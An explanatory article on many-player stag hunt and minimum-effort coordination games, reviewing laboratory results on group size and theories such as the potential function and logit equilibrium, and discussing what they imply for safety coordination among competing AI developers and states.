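# Group size and weakest-link coordination failure in AI development races

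## What is a many-player stag hunt, and why can one player spoil it?

A stag hunt is a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, and by not cooperating if they do not. It is also called the assurance game, because each player needs some assurance that the others will cooperate before joining in. In a weakest-link version, the lowest contribution in the group sets the result for everyone. A common illustration is flood defence on a small island, where each household builds its own stretch of wall and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

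Economists have used these games to study teamwork, public goods and recessions, and scholars of international relations have used them to study arms races. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have described competition between AI developers the same way. If they are right, the number of developers matters a lot, because sixteen parties may be unable to sustain a common effort that two can.

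### Rousseau's hunt

The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which he imagined how early humans first came to rely on one another. In his account, men hunting a deer together all understood that they had to keep to their posts. But if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he went after it and, once he had caught it, "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau blamed a lack of foresight, saying that these people gave no thought even to the next day.

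Game theorists use the story of the hunt without assuming that the hunters are short-sighted. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, points out that the story leaves open the value of a hare, the value of a share of the stag and the hunt's chance of success. In Skyrms's two-hunter version, a hunter who goes after hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise.

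| Your payoff | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which neither hunter chooses at random, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If the other hunter chooses stag, you do better with stag (4 against 3), and if the other chooses hare, you do better with hare (3 against 0). Both hunting stag is the efficient equilibrium, meaning the one that is best for every player.

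Hunting stag is also riskier. If the other hunter joins with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at one half, expects 2 from the stag and hunts hare instead. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

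The better-known model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two accomplices are held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

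Skyrms gives payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma too. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The key difference from the stag hunt is that defecting on someone who cooperates raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3, instead of lowering it from 4 to 3. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among software agents that learn by trial and error, describes stag hunters as defecting out of fear, and players in a prisoner's dilemma as defecting out of both fear and greed.

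Good information may be enough to get players to cooperate in a stag hunt, because a hunter who is sure that the other will join does best by joining too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other player will cooperate doesn't help, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after, earn 5 each. A player who always defects against such a partner earns 4.5, with 3 from the first round and 1 from each of the 1.5 later rounds expected on average. Two constant defectors earn 2.5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets one earns 1.5. These are stag hunt payoffs, because the prospect of future rounds has removed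 the reward for defecting on a conditional cooperator. Each player still has to believe, however, that the other is not a constant defector.

### When everyone must take part

David Hume saw that this kind of trust is harder in larger groups. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can easily know the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought it "difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people to do the same.

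van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, set out the general case. Each of n players picks either a safe action with a fixed payoff or a risky one that pays more as more players choose it. All choosing safety is an equilibrium, and so is all taking the risk. In the strictest version the risky action pays nothing unless all n players choose it, so one absentee does as much damage as a dozen. Every hunter is then a potential spoiler: a player able to undo the benefit of the others' cooperation by acting alone.

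The effect of group size depends on whether success requires everyone to take part. When a fixed number of participants is enough, extra people can make joining safer, and *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) shows that a larger expected group can then make its members more willing to join.

The minimum-effort game, the standard laboratory weakest-link game, replaces the choice between stag and hare with a scale of effort. Each player's payoff is

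a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort), where a is greater than b and b is greater than zero.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, interprets this formula as a stag hunt with many hunters. Each hunter chooses how much effort to put into hunting the stag, and the smallest contribution determines the chance of success. The parameter b represents what the same effort would have earned hunting rabbits. The ratio b/a is the effort cost, c, which is the cost of one more unit of a player's own effort as a share of the gain from raising the group minimum by one unit.

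In the best-known experiments, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, players chose an effort from 1 to 7. a was 20 cents and b was 10 cents, so c was 0.5. Everyone also received 60 cents per round so that no payoff was negative. Some of the payoffs are below.

| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
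| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone chooses 4, a player who goes up to 5 pays another 10 cents and gains nothing, since the minimum stays at 4. A player who goes down to 3 saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. The same reasoning holds at any level as long as a exceeds b, except that nobody can go below 1 or above 7. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum can save money by coming down to it.

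The seven equilibria differ in how much they pay. When all players choose the same effort e, each earns (a − b) × e plus the fixed sum, so each step up pays every player 10 cents more. Only the equilibrium at the top level, 7, is efficient.

If one player out of sixteen drops from 7 to 1, the payoff for each of the other fifteen falls from $1.30 to 10 cents, and the payoff for the player who dropped falls from $1.30 to 70 cents. The weakest link therefore loses money by dropping, unlike a free rider, who profits by relying on other people's contributions.

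A player might choose a low effort because of a slip or a misunderstanding, or out of a reasonable worry that someone else will slip. An effort of 1 guarantees 70 cents, while an effort of 7 may bring anything from 10 cents to $1.30. Crawford traces the difficulty to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other players will do even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. A player who sees that 7 is best for everyone must also expect all the others to find this obvious and to trust that everyone else does too. In the laboratory, pairs usually get past this doubt, but large groups almost never do.

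### The arithmetic of everyone joining

Suppose the stag is worth 10 to each hunter if all n join and 0 otherwise, while a hare is always worth 6. In the minimum-effort game, this is a choice between two effort levels with an effort cost of 0.6. If you think each of the other hunters will independently join with probability q, the chance that they all join is q^(n−1). Hunting stag is then worth 10 × q^(n−1) on average, so it is at least as good as hunting hare when q^(n−1) is 0.6 or more.

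With one other hunter, q must be at least 0.60. In a group of six it must be at least 0.90, and in a group of sixteen, 0.97. The payoffs are the same in each case, and so is the 60% confidence needed in the hunt as a whole. The required q rises because any one of the other hunters can make the hunt fail, and in a group of sixteen there are fifteen of them.

We can do the same calculation with a fixed level of trust. If each hunter is 90% reliable, the stag is worth 9 on average to a hunter in a pair, well above the 6 from a hare. In a group of six it is worth 5.9, slightly less than the hare. In a group of sixteen it is worth about 2.1, so a sensible hunter leaves to hunt hare, even though each companion is still 90% reliable.

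This result does not require distrust. In one variant of Rousseau's example, van Damme and Carlsson give each hunter a small, independent probability ε of running into a tempting hare. A hunter who sees no hare has reason to stay only if the probability that none of the others sees one, (1 − ε)^(n−1), is at least as large as the value of giving up as a share of the stag. With a 5% chance of a hare and the 0.6 ratio used above, a pair meets this condition at 0.95 and a group of six meets it at 0.77, but a group of sixteen falls short at 0.46. For any fixed ε above zero, a large enough group will fail to meet the condition.

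These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the hunters choose independently. If they all respond to the same signal, they tend to join together or stay away together, and the chance that everyone joins falls more slowly as the group grows. In the extreme case, where the others all act as one, q need only be 0.6 for a group of any size. One theory that van Damme and Carlsson review, due to the economist Werner Güth, in effect assumes this extreme case, because each player expects the others to make the same choice as one another. Group size then has no effect on the theory's prediction, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive. Most real groups probably lie between the two cases, so the figures for independent choices are better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

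### What a larger shared prize changes

Raising the reward for success makes the risk more worth taking. If the stag is worth 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the chance that all the others join has to reach only 6% to justify hunting it.

| Group size | Required q, stag pays 10 | Required q, stag pays 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.997 |

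This almost removes the problem for a pair. It helps a group of sixteen hunters, but each must still be fairly sure of every other, and it barely helps Hume's thousand. For a confidence of 0.60 in each other hunter to be enough in a group of six, as it was for a pair, the prize would have to rise from 10 to about 77. For a group of sixteen, it would have to rise to nearly 12,800.

These figures assume that a hunter who joins a failed hunt still gets 0. Higher stakes often make failure worse as well. If the stag is worth 100 but each participant in a failed hunt loses 135, the required probabilities return to 0.60, 0.90 and 0.97.

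Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this kind of reasoning to a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that the better mutual restraint is compared with a mutual race, the less trust each side needs, so even inspections that are far from perfect could support cooperation. This holds if the loss from holding back alone does not grow as well. They assume that being at a rival's mercy is the worst possible outcome for a state, so the argument depends on a mutual race being nearly as bad, through war or loss of control over the technology. Their model also has only two players, and a large benefit from cooperation helps most when there are two.

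### Who the players would be in AI

In AI the players could be companies or states. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concentrates on companies, while Katzke and Futerman focus on the United States and China. "Effort" could mean restraint, such as not training or releasing a system that nobody yet knows how to control, or it could mean safety work, such as testing and security that take time and money. It is unsettled whether the stag hunt fits AI development and, more narrowly, whether the least careful developer sets the level of safety for all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the rivalry of armed states both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* leaves open whether an AI race produces a collective action problem at all. In some models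 of the race, the individual rounds are not stag hunts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earns more than safe development in every round, whatever the rival does, and the penalty comes only at the end, as a risk of losing everything. In the first paper's two-player game, two companies that always play safe do better than two that never do only if that risk can exceed about 13%.

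## What happens when larger groups play the game in the laboratory?

Economists have tested the minimum-effort game on paid volunteers since around 1990. Pairs who keep the same partner usually settle on the highest effort, while groups of six or more usually fall to the lowest within a few rounds. The most notable exceptions are some groups in Copenhagen that did well without any help.

### The first experiments

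*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported the first of these experiments, which used undergraduates at Texas A&M University. In each of seven sessions, a group of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds together, using the effort levels and payoffs from the previous section. Everyone chose at the same time in each round. Each person would earn $13 if everyone in the group chose 7 in all ten rounds, compared with $7 if everyone always chose 1.

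Participants knew the payoffs but could not talk to one another. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort in the group, but not who or how many people had chosen it. In a few cases they announced everyone's efforts, and Crawford concludes from the results that always doing this would have made little difference.

Groups then played further stages, though not every group played all of them. Participants heard the rules of each new stage only when it was about to begin. In a typical two-hour session, a person could earn from $5.74 to $35.30.

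| Stage | Who played together | Cost of one step of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 16 people | 10 cents | 72% chose 1 by round ten |
| 2 | The same people | Nothing | 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% by round five |
| 3 | The same people | 10 cents | 84% chose 1 by round five |
| 4, fixed partners | Pairs | 10 cents | 12 of 14 pairs reached 7 |
| 4, changing partners | Pairs | 10 cents | Efforts showed little or no trend |

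### How the large groups collapsed

In the first round of the large-group games, 31% of participants chose 7 and only 2%, or two of about a hundred people, chose 1, according to Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. But Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* that two of the seven groups had a minimum of 1 in every round. It seems that one very cautious person in each of those groups was enough to bring its minimum down to 1 from the start.

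The other five groups did a little better at first, but no group's minimum ever rose above 4. After round three, the minimum was 1 in all seven groups.

Most people lowered their effort toward the group's minimum, since choosing 7 when the minimum was 1 cost them 60 cents a round. By round ten, 72% of participants were choosing the lowest effort, while the other 28% were still paying for effort that did nothing for the group. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, describe this decline as typical of minimum-effort experiments, in which many people start fairly high but the majority choose a low effort after several rounds.

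### What happened when effort was free

In the second stage the experimenters removed the cost of effort. A person's payoff then depended only on the group minimum, so choosing 7 never paid less than choosing a lower number. Although participants had just been through ten rounds of decline, 84% of them chose 7 straight away, and 96% did by round five.

Size alone therefore does not cause the collapse, since nearly everyone in a group of 14 to 16 will choose the highest effort when it carries no risk. The quick recovery also makes confusion an unlikely explanation for the first stage, because people who had not understood that a higher minimum was better for everyone would have had little reason to raise their effort.

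When effort cost money again in the third stage, 84% of participants were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds, although some of their groups had just been coordinating at an effort of 7.

The arithmetic in the previous section helps to explain why. Suppose that each of 15 other people independently chooses 7 with a probability of 96% and otherwise chooses 1. All of them will choose 7 only 54% of the time. At an effort cost of 0.5, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. Because 54% is barely above that threshold, anyone who expected a few others to become more careful after the cost returned had good reason to choose a low effort too.

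### Why the pairs did better

In the last stage, the experimenters split some of the large groups into pairs. Of the 14 pairs with fixed partners, 12 reached the efficient equilibrium. These same people had just seen their large groups fall to the bottom, so differences in character or understanding cannot explain the contrast. It also seems that a bad experience in a large group need not carry over to a small one.

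Being in a pair was not enough, however, for participants who met a new partner in every round. In the first round, 37% of them chose 7, only slightly more than in the large groups. *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection* (Crawford, 1998) describes very slow convergence after that, with no discernible drift up or down and moderate inefficiency. There were only two such trials, so the details of this result are less certain than the collapse of the large groups.

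A player with a fixed partner has a reason to choose high effort and wait for the partner to match it. Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey, *When and Why?*, describes an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton that isolates this effect in a two-player stag hunt. In the first round, 60% of players chose the risky action when they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when they knew partners would change. The success of pairs therefore depends partly on their small size and partly on the prospect of meeting again.

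### Results by group size

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) compiled the results of several experiments that used versions of the same game. The table below shows the percentage of groups of each size that had each group minimum in round five.

| Group size | Groups | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
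| 3 | 27 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Marc Knez and Colin Camerer ran the experiments with groups of three and six. They also repeated the experiment with fixed pairs, and again most pairs reached the highest level. Groups of three varied widely, with 18% ending at the highest level and 37% at the lowest. None of the ten groups of six had a minimum above 3. Of the 24 groups with six or more members, 22 were at the lowest level by round five.

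The success rate falls more between groups of two and groups of three than the extra person alone would explain. If 86% of pairs hold at 7, and the two members act independently, each must be about 93% reliable. With equally reliable people, about 80% of groups of three and 64% of groups of six would hold at 7. The actual figures were 18% and zero. People in larger groups must either start with less confidence or lose it faster as they react to one another.

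Their first choices suggest that the second of these matters more. Crawford reports in his 1998 lecture notes that first-round efforts were roughly similar across all the main versions of the Texas A&M experiments, and that the results diverged afterwards. Devetag and Ortmann cite a later experiment, with groups of five and seven, in which group size did affect the first round, though it mattered less than whether the second-lowest or fourth-lowest effort determined the payoff.

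The table includes only two groups of nine and five of eight, and none of four or five. It also combines experiments that different researchers ran in different places, so some of the variation between rows may have nothing to do with group size. But other experiments also found that coordination collapses in large groups. Weber ran five more groups of twelve as a comparison for an experiment on growing groups, and none coordinated above the lowest level. Devetag and Ortmann list several other teams who found the same collapse with the original payoffs and 6 to 14 players. Others found it with similar payoffs and a slightly different number of effort levels.

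### The effects of cost and repetition

If the danger comes from wasted effort, lowering the cost of effort should help. Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, tested this with 60 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played in groups of four. Each group played for 15 rounds, then the experimenters formed new groups and assigned each a new effort cost. The costs used were 0.05, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

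As the cost of effort rose from the lowest to the highest of these values, average effort in the last five rounds fell from 4.9 to 1.06. A group of four can therefore end up well above the lowest effort level or almost at it, depending on the cost. At a cost of 0.05, choosing 7 over 1 is worthwhile if you think each of the other three players has at least a 37% chance of choosing 7. At a cost of 0.99, you would need to think that chance was at least 99.7%.

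Low cost made good results more likely but did not guarantee them, since average effort was only 4.9 when effort was almost free. Groups also settled down more quickly when effort was expensive. Average earnings therefore rose slightly at the very highest costs, as people stopped wasting money trying to raise the minimum.

Raising the reward for success can also help. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper made the efficient equilibrium more valuable while keeping the payoff for the lowest effort fixed, and Devetag and Ortmann report that more groups then coordinated successfully.

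The evidence on repeated play is more mixed. In the large Texas A&M groups, the minimum effort fell to the lowest level within ten rounds, and Weber notes that groups that reached this level could not raise their minimum again. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart ran games of up to 90 rounds with groups of eight. They reduced the payoff per round to match, so trying a higher effort once or twice cost very little. Devetag and Ortmann report that the longer games produced better coordination, though groups still did not fully converge on the efficient outcome. The number of rounds did not affect first-round choices.

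What people learn between rounds may matter too. In some experiments, efforts rose when participants could see everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, but in others they did not. Devetag and Ortmann think full information is more likely to help in small groups. This would fit the Texas A&M results, where announcing every effort appeared to do little for groups of 14 to 16.

### The Copenhagen groups

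The main exception to the usual pattern comes from Denmark. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran the standard game in Copenhagen and found that even groups of six frequently reached the highest effort. No group of that size in the table above did so. They compared their results with experiments of the same design in other countries and attributed the difference to the participants. Within their sample, groups with a higher share of Danes had higher minimum efforts.

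This seriously qualifies any claim that six people cannot coordinate, though the experiment was small, with 170 participants and four to eight groups in each version. A later Copenhagen experiment with groups of four, *Do we all coordinate in the long run*, again found that Danish participants tended to start with higher efforts, but groups with more Danes did not coordinate better in the end. The finding about starting efforts therefore looks more reliable than the finding about final coordination.

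The Danish findings fit the logic of the game. Choosing 7 in a group of six is rational if you are confident that the other five will too, and people from different places may have different expectations of strangers. So there is no universal number of players at which cooperation must fail. The figures in Weber's table describe particular groups, mostly students, who faced particular payoffs.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because many changes to the game have improved results. These include lower effort costs, more rounds, smaller steps between effort levels and various forms of communication. Such changes show that coordination can be improved, but they do not contradict the finding that large groups usually collapse in the basic game, which the same survey shows is easy to reproduce. In 2006 Devetag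 and Ortmann thought that the experiments still differed in too many ways for a formal meta-analysis to separate the effects of each change.

### From students to AI developers and states

The participants in these experiments were not running companies or governments. Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers in this field often appeal to real-world problems but rarely check how closely their games match those problems. Some of the differences should make coordination easier for competing AI developers than for the participants, and others should make it harder.

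The ban on talking probably makes coordination look harder in the laboratory than it would be for companies and states, which can explain their intentions, sign agreements and allow inspections. The students could only write down a number. Companies and states also deal with the same rivals for years, which is closer to having a fixed partner than a new one in every round. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit found that a public recommendation to choose the highest effort worked in groups that stayed together, but not in groups whose members changed. However, Weber notes that large groups still find coordination difficult when they can communicate.

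Weber also points out that many successful firms are far larger than any group in the laboratory. This gives little reason for optimism about AI. A firm has managers who can set targets and dismiss people, whereas rival AI companies and rival states have no common manager. Firms that fail to coordinate also tend to disappear, so we mostly see those that succeeded.

Other differences make the real problem harder. In the laboratory, everyone had the same payoffs, and high effort was worthwhile for each person if the others chose it. AI developers differ in money, skill and exposure to competition, so a safety measure that one developer can easily adopt may ruin another. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of finding high effort not worthwhile even when all the others choose it. The chance that a group includes at least one such developer is about 10% for a pair and 56% for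 a group of sixteen. A group with such a developer could not cooperate at the highest level, however much the others trusted each other, unless somebody changed that developer's incentives.

Players in the laboratory also never gained by choosing less effort than the rest of their group, but a developer that cuts back on safety while its rivals do not might win customers or reach an important capability first. If that gain is large enough, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and the laboratory results overstate how well even two developers would coordinate on safety.

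The students also knew exactly what each outcome would pay, and knew that the others knew this too. Developers and governments, by contrast, disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A developer or government that thinks the danger is small will see little benefit in raising the lowest standard of safety, and its rivals may not know that it holds this view. There is also no experimenter to announce the true minimum after each round, and much safety work takes place inside companies, where outsiders cannot easily judge its quality.

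The effect of larger stakes is less clear. Multiplying every payoff by a million would leave the effort cost unchanged, although it might make people more cautious. The size of the loss from wasted effort relative to the gain from a higher minimum matters more. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the gain from raising the minimum is enormous, and the situation may resemble Myung and Romero's groups with low effort costs. If careful developers are likely to go out of business, it may be closer to their groups with high effort costs. We do not know which is closer to the truth, and this may differ between companies and states.

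It is also hard to say how executives or officials would compare with students. Executives and officials have advisers and more time to think, but they answer to shareholders or voters who may not share their view of the risks. The Copenhagen results give reason not to assume that one population will behave like another.

Finally, students who began with different efforts lost some cents and could try again in the next round. In the Texas A&M experiments with changing partners, 37% of people chose 7 in the first round, so two people drawn at random would both have chosen 7 only about 14% of the time. If a single failure in AI development could be irreversible, even two developers might not have enough rounds to learn to trust each other.

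## Why does coordination get worse as the group grows?

One person's low effort is enough to spoil the result for everyone, and a larger group has more people who might choose low effort. Most explanations start from this, but it doesn't show how large a group can get before coordination fails, or why anyone would choose low effort. Economists have proposed several theories to answer these questions, but each mispredicts some of the experimental results.

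### The same equilibria at every size

Standard game theory does little to explain why larger groups coordinate worse. In the minimum-effort game, if all the others choose the same effort, your best reply is to match it. This is true however many players there are, so the equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same at every group size.

Crawford points out that game theorists' usual tests for ruling out implausible equilibria do not separate these ones. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, requires an equilibrium to survive a very small chance of mistakes. Every common effort level passes, because matching the others is strictly better than any alternative, even with a small enough chance of mistakes. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the rest, the players will play it. This rule predicts the highest effort at every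 group size, which is wrong for most large groups.

Allowing players to randomise makes the theory fit worse, because it adds equilibria in which people in larger groups choose the higher effort more often. Cartwright (2018), in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game*, works out the full set of equilibria. With seven effort levels there are 28: seven in which everyone chooses the same level, and 21 in which every player randomises between the same two levels. In each of those 21, a player chooses the higher level with probability c^(1/(n−1)), where c is the effort cost and n is the group size. At an effort cost of 0.5, this is 50% in a pair and 95% in a group of sixteen. People randomise only when both levels give the same average payoff. For that, the chance that all the others choose the higher level must be exactly c, so each of them must choose it more often when the group is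 larger.

### The potential function

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, choose among the equilibria with a potential function. This is a single formula for the whole group that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes effort. For the minimum-effort game, with payoffs scaled so that one more step of the group minimum is worth 1 to each player, it is

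V = (lowest effort in the group) − c × (sum of all efforts).

If you raise your effort by one step, your payoff changes by whatever the minimum gains, minus c, and V changes by the same amount. Players who each look after their own payoff therefore push V upwards. At a common effort e, the efforts add up to n × e, so

V = e × (1 − nc).

V is greatest at the highest effort when nc is below 1, and at the lowest effort when nc is above 1. Players are predicted to end up where V is greatest, so the predicted effort now depends on group size.

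V counts the shared benefit once but counts every player's costs, so it does not measure how well off the group is. The players' total payoff at a common effort e is n × (1 − c) × e, which rises with e at every group size.

With two players and two effort levels, the rule matches the risk dominance test from the stag hunt, so high effort is the safer choice when c is below one half.

The rule can also be derived for larger groups. Suppose you have no idea how reliable the other players are, so you assume that each will choose high effort with the same probability q and treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability you should assign to all the others choosing high effort is then the average of q^(n−1), which is 1/n. High effort is the better choice if 1/n is greater than c, or equivalently if nc is below 1.

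In the Texas A&M experiments, c was 0.5 and the large groups had 14 to 16 members, so nc was between 7 and 8. When effort was free, nc was zero. Goeree and Holt describe these values as rather extreme, which may be why behaviour changed so sharply between the two stages. For the pairs, nc was exactly 1, so V is zero at every common effort and the rule gives no prediction. This fits the pairs whose partners changed every round, whose efforts showed little or no trend. It does not explain why most pairs with fixed partners reached the highest effort.

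The dividing line is at n = 1/c, which is two players when the effort cost c is 0.5, four when it is 0.25 and ten when it is 0.1, so pairs are not special in themselves. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer found that groups of three did much worse than pairs. They thought a third player made a difference in kind, because each player then has to think about what the others believe about one another. Under the nc rule, the big drop between two and three players comes from the effort cost of 0.5 that they used.

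If the rule applied to AI developers, the number that could sustain a high effort would depend on c, the cost of safety work that others fail to match. Five developers could sustain it if c were below 0.2, but ten could do so only if c were below 0.1. We cannot infer the value of c for AI safety from the laboratory results.

### Adding errors

Maximising V always gives an extreme answer, with everyone at the top or everyone at the bottom. Real players are more scattered. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often but make errors, and expect others to do the same. In the logit version, the probability of choosing an effort is proportional to

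exp(expected payoff ÷ μ),

where μ is the amount of noise. When μ is close to zero, people almost always choose the best option. When it is very large, they choose almost at random. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones at any level of noise in between.

Group size enters through the expected gain from a little more effort. Let F(e) be the chance that any one other player chooses an effort of e or less. Raising your own effort above e lifts the minimum only if all the others are above e too, so the expected gain is

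(1 − F(e))^(n−1) − c.

As with the stag hunters who all had to join, the first term shrinks as the group grows, while the cost stays the same.

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, applied this idea to a game in which effort can take any value in a range. They found that the game has exactly one logit equilibrium for a given amount of noise, and that efforts in it fall as the cost of effort or the number of players rises. The equilibrium also maximises what they call stochastic potential, which is the average value of V plus a term that grows with the spread of choices. As the noise shrinks, this term disappears and the nc rule applies again.

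A version with only two effort levels, one step apart, is easier to work through. If p is the probability that each player chooses high effort, then in equilibrium

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(p^(n−1) − c) ÷ μ)).

Suppose the effort cost is 0.25 and the noise is 0.2. In a pair, if your partner chooses high effort 97% of the time, high effort earns you 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72 more than low effort on average. Dividing by 0.2 gives 3.6, which in the formula means you also choose high effort 97% of the time, so the pair is in equilibrium.

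| Group size | nc | High-effort equilibrium | Tipping point | Low-effort equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 97% | – | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | 97% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 96% | 82% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.25 | – | – | 22% |
| 16 | 4.00 | – | – | 22% |

The percentages are the share of the time that each player chooses high effort. Groups of three and four each have a high-effort and a low-effort equilibrium, with a tipping point between them. A group of three that starts above 50% tends to move up to the high-effort equilibrium, but a group of four has to start above 82%. Groups of five or more have only the low-effort equilibrium. It stays at about 22% instead of zero because a player who chooses high effort by mistake loses only 0.25, not much more than the noise.

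To see why five players cannot stay at the top, suppose that p, each player's chance of choosing high effort, starts at 96%, the equilibrium for four players. The chance that the four others all choose high effort is then 85%, and the formula gives 95% as each player's response. The response to 95% is slightly lower again. If players keep responding to the previous round in this way, p is still about 87% after ten rounds but falls to 58% by round thirteen and 23% by round fifteen. It falls because each player reacts to a small drop in the others' reliability and these reactions build on one another, even though nobody has become less careful or less well disposed.

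These group sizes depend on the amount of noise. If it is 0.12 instead of 0.2, even a group of sixteen has both a low-effort equilibrium and a high-effort one, in which each player chooses high effort 99.7% of the time. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, notes that games with a limited number of choices can have several logit equilibria, and that where people start can then determine which one they reach. Stochastic potential can be used to select between the equilibria. In the example above, it is greater at the high-effort equilibrium for three players and at the low-effort one for four.

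Students do not have to solve equations like these to reach a logit equilibrium. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models people who adjust their choices towards higher payoffs, faster when there is more to gain, but who are also subject to random shocks that represent miscalculation, curiosity or boredom. In any game that has a potential function, their choices settle into a logit equilibrium. The model assumes that people respond to how the whole population behaves, which makes more sense when partners change every round than when they stay the same.

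### Goeree and Holt's test

The Nash equilibria are the same for any effort cost c between 0 and 1, so Goeree and Holt could test the potential function by changing only c. They ran six sessions of ten students at the University of Virginia. The students played ten rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each time, and chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions. Each student earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own effort. Goeree and Holt chose this range to avoid an obvious round number that students might settle on, and they left numerical examples out of the instructions for the same reason.

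In three sessions c was 1/4, so nc was 0.5, and in the other three c was 3/4, so nc was 1.5. First-round choices were similar at both costs, averaging near 140, the middle of the range. By the fifth round, choices clearly differed between the two sets of sessions.

| Effort cost | Effort that maximises V | Logit equilibrium | Average in rounds 8–10 | Averages of the three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
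| 1/4 | 170 | 154 | 159 | 151, 166, 159 |
| 3/4 | 110 | 126 | 126 | 131, 112, 135 |

The nc rule correctly predicts which way average effort moves but overstates how far. More time didn't close the gap. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, average effort stopped moving towards the ends of the range after round six or seven. The logit predictions are much closer to the results, partly because Goeree and Holt chose the amount of noise, 7.4 cents (about 0.12 of the 60-cent range of efforts), to fit these same results.

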